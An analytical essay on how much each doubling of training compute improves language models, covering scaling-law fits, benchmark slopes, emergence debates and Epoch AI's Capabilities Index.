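Developers now often depart from the best split on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, which researchers call overtraining, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

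With the corrected constants, training on 200 tokens per parameter gives a reducible loss about 8% higher than the best split of the same compute, equivalent to losing two-thirds of a doubling. The model is, however, about a third of the size. Each doubling of compute still cuts reducible loss by 11.5%, almost the same rate as at the best split, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Gopher had too few tokens, about one per parameter, and by the same formula a well-split run could have reached its loss with half the compute. An analyst who compares a badly split old model like Gopher with a well-split new one would therefore misattribute a doubling's worth of gain that came from the better split.

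These estimates are less reliable far from the best split, where Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula makes its largest errors. They trained 134 models of their own, fitted both formulas to the smaller runs, and used them to predict the loss of three larger runs of about 10^22 FLOP, roughly ten times the compute of the largest run in the main grid. The Chinchilla formula missed by 5.2% on average and the version with k by 0.7%. A doubling at that scale lowers total loss by only about 1.8%, so a 5.2% error is as large as the effect of around three doublings. On the other set of runs, the two formulas did almost equally well for the largest models, with errors of 2.5% for Chinchilla and 2.3% for the version with k.

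### Extrapolating beyond the runs

Even with the right formula, the data may not determine the constants well enough for a long extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of runs, including Meta's for Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well and extended all the fits to 300 times the largest training compute, or 8.2 doublings. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, or 3.8 to 7.2 doublings.

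Part of the spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit, as it had in the original Chinchilla study. Better fitting does not always remove the spread. In artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still implied amounts of compute that differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for extremes, so their ranges show which forecasts the data cannot rule out but not how likely each one is. Still, forecasters can be much more confident in a figure of 10% to 12% per doubling within the range of the fitted runs than several tenfold increases beyond it.

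### From loss to ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show what a model can do. For Chinchilla, with the corrected constants, one more doubling of computing power would lower the total loss from 1.974 to 1.956. The typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) would rise from 13.9% to 14.1%. That change does not show whether the model could now solve an equation or find a bug in a program. It might come from slightly better guesses at common words, or from a new skill that matters for only a few tokens in a thousand.

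Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide qualitative changes in what a model can do, much as steady economic growth does not reveal which technologies produced it. Test scores may also track the loss only loosely, according to research cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting the loss first and then the score from it compounds the errors of both steps.

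## Single benchmarks: percentage points per doubling

A benchmark score measures ability more directly than loss does, because it counts correct answers. Researchers can plot scores against training compute and read off the gain in percentage points per doubling of compute. This gain depends heavily on the benchmark and the models they plot.

### Accuracy against training compute

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted results on two benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of school mathematics competitions. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and about 17 on MATH Level 5 with each tenfold increase in training compute, or 3.6 and 5.1 points per doubling.

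Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did no better on GPQA Diamond than the 25% expected from guessing. Some, such as Yi-1.5-34B at 6%, did worse because they did not follow the required answer format.

The sample is small. Epoch AI's table for the two plots runs to October 2024, although Denain also mentions a few later models. The table gives training compute estimates for 20 of the 48 GPQA Diamond entries and 12 of the 42 MATH Level 5 entries. A straight line fitted to the 14 GPQA entries with at least 10^24 FLOP rises by only about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of about 3, so the published figure of 12 points probably depends heavily on the later models. A line fitted to the 12 MATH entries rises by about 10 points per tenfold increase, with a standard error of about 7.

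Some of the compute estimates are rough too. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of more than five, and the estimate for the Chinese model GLM-4 could be off by a factor of ten either way. Random errors in these estimates tend to flatten a fitted line.

Denain calls the MATH trend much noisier than the GPQA one. In the table, Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B all took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train but scored 22%, 39% and 58% on MATH. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap between the lowest and highest scores equals seven doublings. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% to GPT-4's 33% with a twentieth of the compute. Denain attributes the better results of newer models at equal compute to algorithmic progress.

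Many of the best models are missing from the trends because their developers have not published enough to estimate their compute. One is OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, it beat the best downloadable model of its time by 20 points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on MATH Level 5. Adding o1 might not improve the estimate, since part of its lead came from using extra compute while answering.

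Pairs of models from the same family give a cleaner comparison. In the table below, 8B means 8 billion parameters.

| Pair | Doublings | GPQA Diamond | Points per doubling | MATH Level 5 | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 3.5 | 30% to 38% | 2.3 | 8% to 22% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 2.3 | 45% to 51% | 2.6 | 39% to 45% | 2.6 |

All four rates are lower than Denain's, as one would expect if the pooled slopes include some software progress. But two pairs are too few to confirm this explanation, especially since Epoch AI reports standard deviations of 2 to 4 points for the GPQA scores.

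### Close to full marks

These slopes apply to a past stage of progress. Epoch AI lists GPQA Diamond scores of 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. Developers report that the best models now score around 96%, and Epoch AI has found that most developers' figures for this benchmark closely match the results of its independent tests.

No model can gain 12 points from 96%. Suppose accuracy p follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of training compute, and ignore guessing. The slope at any point is then

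β·p·(1 − p)

where β sets the overall steepness. If the slope is 12 points per tenfold at 50%, β is 0.12/0.25 = 0.48, and the slope elsewhere follows.

| Accuracy | Points per tenfold | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| 87% | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 96% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

At a score of 96%, doubling computing power adds about one correct answer out of 198. The standard error from chance on a test of that length is about 1.4 points, so the gain would be too small to detect in a single run. A curve that starts from the guessing rate of 25% gives a slightly higher slope at 96%, about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power. Errors in the answer key would make the real curve flatten sooner, because even a perfect model would then score below 100%.

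By the same curve, compute alone can explain little of the recent rise. Claude 3 Opus scored 48% in March 2024, and Grok 4 reached 87% sixteen months later. That gain would take about 14 doublings, or 11 if the curve starts at the guessing rate. At 2.3 doublings a year, that is five or six years of growth. Better software, training in reasoning and more computing per answer must have produced most of the gain.

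### Curves across many models

Forecasters who want more than a slope need a method they can test on models left out of the fit. The simplest such method pools published results and fits a single curve. Owen (2024) did this with public models from different families, using straight lines and S-shaped curves to predict benchmark performance from scale. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that such pooling is weak because families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. A single curve treats the software multiplier A in the general formula as the same for every model.

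Ruan and colleagues allowed for differences between model families. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual understanding. They used principal component analysis to find a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second, weighted towards mathematics and programming, and a third, weighted mostly towards programming, raised the total to about 97%.

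Within a family, the main ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and compute explained over 90% of its variation. Ruan and colleagues write this as

S = θ·log C + ν

where θ and ν have their own values for each family. The gain per doubling, θ·log 2, therefore differs between families, and no single rate applies to all models. A logistic curve then converts these abilities into the score on whichever harder task the researcher wants to predict.

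To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train Llama-2-7B, and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. On four tasks that earlier researchers had called unpredictable, its squared errors were much smaller than those of predictions based on training compute. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1-405B, which used about 450 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The predictions matched the new models' scores well.

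This success is of limited use for estimating what a doubling is worth, because the method needs a new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks before it can predict the score on a harder one. Forecasting the score of a model that nobody has trained still requires θ and ν for its family, and a new training recipe can change both. The method does show that abilities rise together, which also lets researchers combine many benchmarks into one scale.

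### One recipe, twelve benchmarks

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, removed differences between recipes by training all the models themselves. They made 130 runs, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested the results on twelve benchmarks. With 20 tokens per parameter, they found that accuracy Q follows

−ln Q = A/C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark (A here is not the software multiplier). For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as 0. Each doubling of compute multiplies −ln Q by 2^(−α), just as it multiplies the reducible loss by a constant factor. The percentage of correct answers still traces an S-shaped curve. Its slope is α·Q·(−ln Q) per unit of ln C, which is steepest at 37%. If this law has a slope of 12 points per tenfold at 50%, the slope at 96% is 1.4 points, slightly less than on the logistic curve.

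The formula, fitted to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A more flexible formula with a bend in the middle had an average error of 2.5 points. A version that treats parameters and tokens separately, as the Chinchilla formula does, was off by 1.8 points on held-out runs, including runs with 160 tokens per parameter.

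These errors are small, but 6.7 times is only 2.7 doublings, and the largest runs used about a twelve-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing from the fit. Their law therefore describes how accuracy grows once a model has begun to succeed at a task, but a forecaster cannot use it to predict when that will happen.

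In the same experiments, Krajewski and colleagues varied inference compute by letting models make up to k attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. For a fixed training budget, −ln Q fell roughly as a power of k. It fell faster for models with more training compute, so doubling the number of attempts helps those models more by this measure. The average error on held-out cases was 2.8 points.

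### The best score for a given budget

Developers post-train models in many different ways before deploying them, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 further models. The models were released between 2022 and March 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of models at every level of compute. The table gives their estimates for 10^24 FLOP.

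| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable accuracy | Change in the curve over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some upward movement early on |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
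| GPQA | Advanced science | 42.4% | Stable |

They checked the curves by dividing the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitting a curve to one period and testing it on the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in that share was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. These errors are not comparable with Krajewski and colleagues' errors, which are in accuracy rather than in the share of models below a curve.

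The test also covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods. It shows that some curves stay valid for a few months as training recipes change, but it gives no evidence about training runs larger than those used to fit the curves.

Mathematics is the clear exception to this stability. Later models scored higher with the same pre-training compute, so a forecaster using an old curve would have underestimated the attainable score. Base models, which have had no post-training, scored far below the attainable level on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, but close to it on MMLU-Pro. Post-training evidently adds much more to some scores than to others, and that gain should not be attributed to a doubling of pre-training compute. Some base models even scored lower than others trained with less compute.

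### Sudden jumps

All these methods assume that accuracy rises smoothly. But in the early 2020s, researchers reported many tasks on which small models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded, and they called such abilities emergent. If a score stays near zero for ten doublings and then shoots up, a rate measured on the flat part can't predict the rise.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

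| Chance of each digit being right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The chance of getting each digit right rises and the number of errors falls in equal steps, but the share of fully correct answers rises faster and faster. A small test makes this rise look more abrupt, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

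Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers turned the jumps into steady improvement, although the models' outputs were the same. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The researchers also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. Over 92% involved one of two all-or-nothing measures, which give credit only for an exact match or for ranking the right option first.

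Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models' performance during training on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Performance improved only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. They found the same threshold when they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the right option, or with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

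*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared models that differed in their random starting point. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure (the highest loss on any token of the answer). In such cases, extra compute may change the odds of landing in the better cluster more than it improves a typical model.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the statistics behind the BIG-Bench result. Schaeffer and colleagues measured emergence by dividing the total change in performance by the median change from one model to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5 by this method, which is below the threshold for emergence despite the jump at the end. The objection weakens the claim that most measures show no emergence, but it does not affect the arithmetic experiments,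 in which the researchers rescored the same outputs.

A steep but smooth curve can also look like a break when few models are tested. Ruan and colleagues used dozens of models and found smooth S-shaped curves on four BIG-Bench tasks that others had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They could often use models that scored barely above chance to predict where the rise would come. The dispute matters less for a rate per doubling, because many users need the whole answer to be right, and the gain in fully correct answers varies greatly from one doubling to the next even if every jump is a product of scoring.

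### Scores that follow no simple curve

Some tasks do not show steady improvement. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance followed a nearly straight line on only 18 of them (39%) when plotted against a simple transformation of the pre-training loss. On the rest, performance fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

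The pattern also changed with the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores showed no consistent trend for one group's models but followed a clean curve for another's. The two groups used different network designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

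The 39% figure overstates the problem for forecasters, partly because Lourie and colleagues counted tasks with an S-shaped rise as failures. Such a rise is hard to extrapolate from its early part, but Ruan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues fit that shape. The study also tested predictions of score from loss, which is only one of the two steps from compute to score. It is still a warning about choosing benchmarks after seeing the results. Krajewski and colleagues' small errors come from twelve popular tests, one family of recipes and runs already above chance, so a forecaster cannot assume errors that small for a new task.

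Poor tuning may explain part of the irregularity. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. They could not recover a scaling law for the loss from the smaller models when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Good settings were also rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Researchers who give every size the same limited tuning will therefore tend to underrate their small models, which exaggerates the gain per doubling. Irregular test scores have other causes as well. Lourie and colleagues review research showing that carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

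### Training on test-like tasks

Training a model on material that resembles a test can raise its score without making it more capable in general. Practice with multiple-choice questions, for example, teaches a model the format and some of the content. Such training differs from contamination, in which the training data includes the test questions themselves.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, adjusted for this kind of practice by giving all the models the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing them. Before the adjustment, newer models got higher MMLU scores than older ones with the same pre-training compute. After it, a single curve fitted both groups. Accuracy also began to rise at a much smaller scale, and most apparent emergence disappeared, including cases that the choice of measure could not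 explain.

This suggests another explanation for Denain's observation that newer models do better at equal compute. On MMLU, at least, much of what looks like algorithmic progress may be better preparation for the test. In a pooled sample, the estimated gain per doubling is too high if the models with the most compute are also the newest and best prepared, and too low if small recent models have had the most preparation. Comparing models within one family avoids this problem only if every size had the same preparation.

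## A combined capability index: Epoch AI's estimate

A benchmark can only distinguish between models whose ability is close to its difficulty. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande. A rate in percentage points per doubling therefore becomes outdated when its benchmark does. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tried to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

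### Joining the benchmarks

The method uses the logistic curve of item response theory, score = 1/(1 + e^(−α·(S − D))), where S is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3.

The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because they give little help in comparing one benchmark with another. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself and collected the other scores from outside sources, which often tested different models under different conditions.

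Each model has one unknown (its capability) and each benchmark has two (its difficulty and slope). Fixing WinoGrande's difficulty and slope by convention removes two of the 255 unknowns. The researchers chose the other 253 values to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. Choosing a different reference benchmark changed the results very little. The fit used neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume any link between capability and compute.

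To test the formula on scores it had not been fitted to, the researchers divided the data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Some of that accuracy comes from the formula's estimates of how hard each benchmark is. Within a single benchmark, the fitted formula explained on average 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. An error of 10 points is small compared with the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on most tests, but larger than the effect of one doubling of training compute.

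### The gain from one doubling

Ho and colleagues estimated k, the rise in capability per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models. The estimates were 0.18 for the first Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and averaged 0.168.

Doubling computing power adds k·ln 2 units to the index. At the average slope, k = 0.168, the gain is 0.168 × 0.693 = 0.116 units, and it ranges from 0.08 to 0.14 across the three generations. A gain of 0.116 units raises a score of 50% to 53% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to 59% on one with a slope of 3.

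On the same scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, 2.65. With software fixed, closing that gap would take about nine doublings, or about 520 times the compute. GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new training run would need about 10^28 FLOP, roughly twenty times as much as Grok 4's. The gap would take 7.6 doublings (190 times the compute) with the slope for Llama 2 and 12.6 (6,300 times) with the slope for Llama 3.1. But Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 was trained with only about five times GPT-4's compute, around a fifth of Grok 4's.

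The ECI uses larger numbers than the paper for convenience. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper these models are 0.84 units apart, so one unit is worth about 24 ECI points and a doubling is worth about 2.8 points. The last column below converts all the paper's slopes to ECI points. Epoch AI has not published these converted figures.

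| Models used | k | Units per doubling | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Llama (first generation) | 0.18 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| Average of the three Llama generations | 0.168 | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.15 | 3.6 |

Ho and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family out of their main estimate because they excluded distilled models, which get part of their ability from a larger model. Including Qwen 2.5 would lower the average only slightly, to 0.1625.

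The slope for all models includes some software progress, and Ho and colleagues say it is biased upwards. They also ran a regression that included both compute and release date. They estimated a yearly gain of 0.37 units at fixed compute and equated it with a 20-fold reduction in the compute needed. These figures imply a k of about 0.12. Controlling for date therefore nearly halves the pooled slope, bringing it down to the Llama 3.1 slope. But compute and date rise together, so a regression can't separate their effects very reliably.

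ECI values that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a more direct check. If all the models in a generation trained on the same amount of text, their compute is proportional to their number of parameters. On that assumption, a line fitted to the four Llama 2 models rises by 3.8 points per doubling of compute, and a line fitted to the three Llama 3.1 models rises by about 2.4. Both rates are a little above the converted figures of 3.3 and 2.0, probably because Epoch AI has refitted the index with more data since the paper. Overall, the rate is about 3 points per doubling, though this could easily be off by a point either way.

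### The index since 2023

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

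These values come from the September table, and newer models have since overtaken Claude Fable 5. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the best score at 174 but does not name the model. According to Epoch AI, the top two models on the index by mid-November 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The 174 can't be added directly to the table, because Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 instead of 126. Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, so old scores change when new results come in, and on 4 November it also switched to a Bayesian method of fitting the index. If GPT-5 is still at 150, its lead over GPT-4 has grown from 24 points to 28, although neither model has changed. A ninth of the gap would then be 3.1 points instead of 2.6, so a rate in ECI points is only meaningful together with the edition of the index used to calculate it.

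Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change came at roughly the same time as reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning training has risen by only 6. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on the company's V3, scores 6.6 points higher than V3. At 3 points per doubling, it would take more than two doublings of training compute to add that much.

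Ho and colleagues had found the same break in April 2024 with their own data. The slope rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for declaring an acceleration. On artificial data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. When they added the sparse results from 2019 to 2022, the break moved to the middle of 2024 and the increase shrank to a factor of 1.7. Some acceleration is likely, since it appears with both choices of data and reasoning training is an obvious cause, but its size is much less certain.

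None of this means a doubling of compute has become worth more. At 3 points per doubling and 2.3 doublings a year, growth in training compute would add about 7 points a year both before and after the break.

### Llama as a stand-in for the frontier

The estimate of k comes from twelve models made by one company, all far below the present frontier. In the September table, their scores range from 96 for the smallest first-generation Llama to 129 for Llama 3.1-405B, which is more than 30 points below Claude Fable 5. None of the twelve was trained to reason at length before answering. Anyone who applies their slope to a new frontier model is assuming that compute raises scores at the same rate for models that are trained differently and score much higher.

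The individual scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for the smallest Llama runs from 86 to 103, which is as wide as the estimated gain from about six doublings of computing power. Llama 2-34B scores slightly lower than Llama 2-13B, which has less than half as many parameters. Errors for models of the same family are probably partly shared, which makes the slope more reliable than these intervals suggest, but four models are too few to average out much noise.

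Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low slope for Llama 3.1. Distillation could have explained it, since a small model taught by a large one scores higher than its compute would predict, which flattens the line. But as far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the small Llama 3.1 models, and they kept the family in the average because they had no strong reason to drop it. The low value might be noise, or it might mean that k is lower for newer training recipes or larger amounts of compute, in which case it is the most relevant of the three values.

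The gain in ECI per doubling may shrink as Llama 3.1 models get larger. The score rises by about 3.2 points per doubling from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but by only 1.4 from 70 to 405 billion. However, the 8-billion model's interval runs from 104 to 121, and a score near the top of that range would make the line straight. Ho and colleagues looked for differences between levels of compute in their own data and concluded that they had too little data to test for them. The formula assumes the same slope at every scale because nobody has the data to fit a more accurate one.

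Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 gives a rougher test over a longer distance. In the version of the fit that includes older models, GPT-3 scores 1.01 and GPT-4 scores 1.62, a gain of 0.61 units. Training compute rose about 67-fold between them, from 3 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At k = 0.168, that increase alone should have added 0.71 units, which is more than the whole observed gain, even though software also improved over those three years. At k = 0.12, it would have added 0.50. Either the score for GPT-3, which is based on few results, is too high, or the average k is too high for this part of the scale.

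Another problem is that Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same two trillion tokens, so the larger models' extra compute went entirely into size. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, growing from 7 to 70 billion parameters on that much text removes about 14% of the reducible loss per doubling of compute, compared with 11.6% when a developer divides compute optimally between size and text. The smaller models had more text than was optimal for their size, so adding parameters helped more than usual. If capability follows the loss, the Llama 2 slope somewhat overstates the gain from doubling compute and dividing it optimally.

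Some of these problems could make the estimate too high and others too low, and a reasoning model might gain more from a doubling than any Llama model did. Still, the date-adjusted regression, the GPT-3 comparison and the newest Llama family all give values at the lower end of the range, so 2 to 3 ECI points per doubling is a more cautious estimate than 3 to 4.

### One number for many abilities

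The index gives each model a single number, although models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues looked for these differences by comparing models' actual benchmark scores with the scores they had predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

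Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had already found a similar pattern by applying principal component analysis, the method that Ruan and colleagues used, to nearly the same data. Two components accounted for most of the differences in scores. The first was close to the general capability that the index measures. The second combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and Burnham called it "Claudiness" because that profile is common among Claude models.

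More recent models are uneven too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by only 69.9% to 65.5% on a coding benchmark, but by 64.9% to 29.8% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. One overall score for each model can't predict both gaps. A doubling of compute may likewise improve some abilities more than others, and k gives only an average weighted by whichever benchmarks are in the index.

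That selection favours mathematics and reasoning. It also affects the weights arbitrarily, since splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence. The overall trend does not depend much on the exact list. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median yearly growth in the best score was 0.54 units, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They did not report the same test for k.

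Developers may also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers publicise with ones they don't, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that both groups were about equally hard. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised ones. The difference was not statistically significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size. But doubling training compute is also estimated to raise capability by 0.12 units, so a bias too small for this test to detect could still distort comparisons between individual models.

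The index does not account for speed or price. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. A buyer might care more about the cost than the points. The index also mixes the effects of training and inference compute. OpenAI's Pro models spend more computing on each answer than the standard versions, and in the September table they score 0.3 (GPT-5 Pro) to 3.0 (GPT-5.5 Pro) points higher. The larger gain is worth about one doubling of training compute.

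### Whether capability has a vertical axis

On a chart of the index, the horizontal axis can show years or computing power, both of which have real units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the vertical axis has no real units. In his view, benchmarks can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

His argument begins with the logistic curve, which converts benchmark percentages into distances. With a slope of 1, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of capability. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the same three steps would be in the proportion 23 to 15 to 7. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it predicted held-back scores as well as the logistic curve, explaining 87% of the variation compared with 86%. The data therefore don't show which rule is right, although the two would space the models differently.

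Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since changing the curve would alter the distances between neighbouring models but leave the broad trend much the same. He is more worried that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If true progress slowed while each new benchmark distinguished more finely between similar models, scores would keep climbing at the usual pace. The statistical fit can detect this only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has exactly the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

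Lewis applies this to the acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and tasks with many steps. By his calculation, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the index may have begun to measure what the new models were best at. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and the explanation is hard to test because the new benchmarks also appeared when older ones were becoming too easy to be useful.

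A stricter version of item response theory gives every question the same slope. This would yield a true unit, because one more unit of ability would multiply the odds of success on every question by the same factor. Lewis accepts this but says the unit would only measure how well models answer benchmark questions. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test when a friend gets four is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better. Models that do well on benchmarks can also still fall short on real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI.

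The best reply is to make a weaker claim about what an ECI point measures. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI score into an expected score on each benchmark. An analyst who says that a doubling adds 3 points can simply mean that scores on a wide range of tests will rise by the amounts those curves give, which anyone can check against the next model. This doesn't require the ECI to be a true unit of capability, and the errors on held-back scores show how accurate the prediction is likely to be. A drift in the tests towards reasoning isn't necessarily a distortion either, since reasoning may matter more in the harder work that people now want from AI systems.

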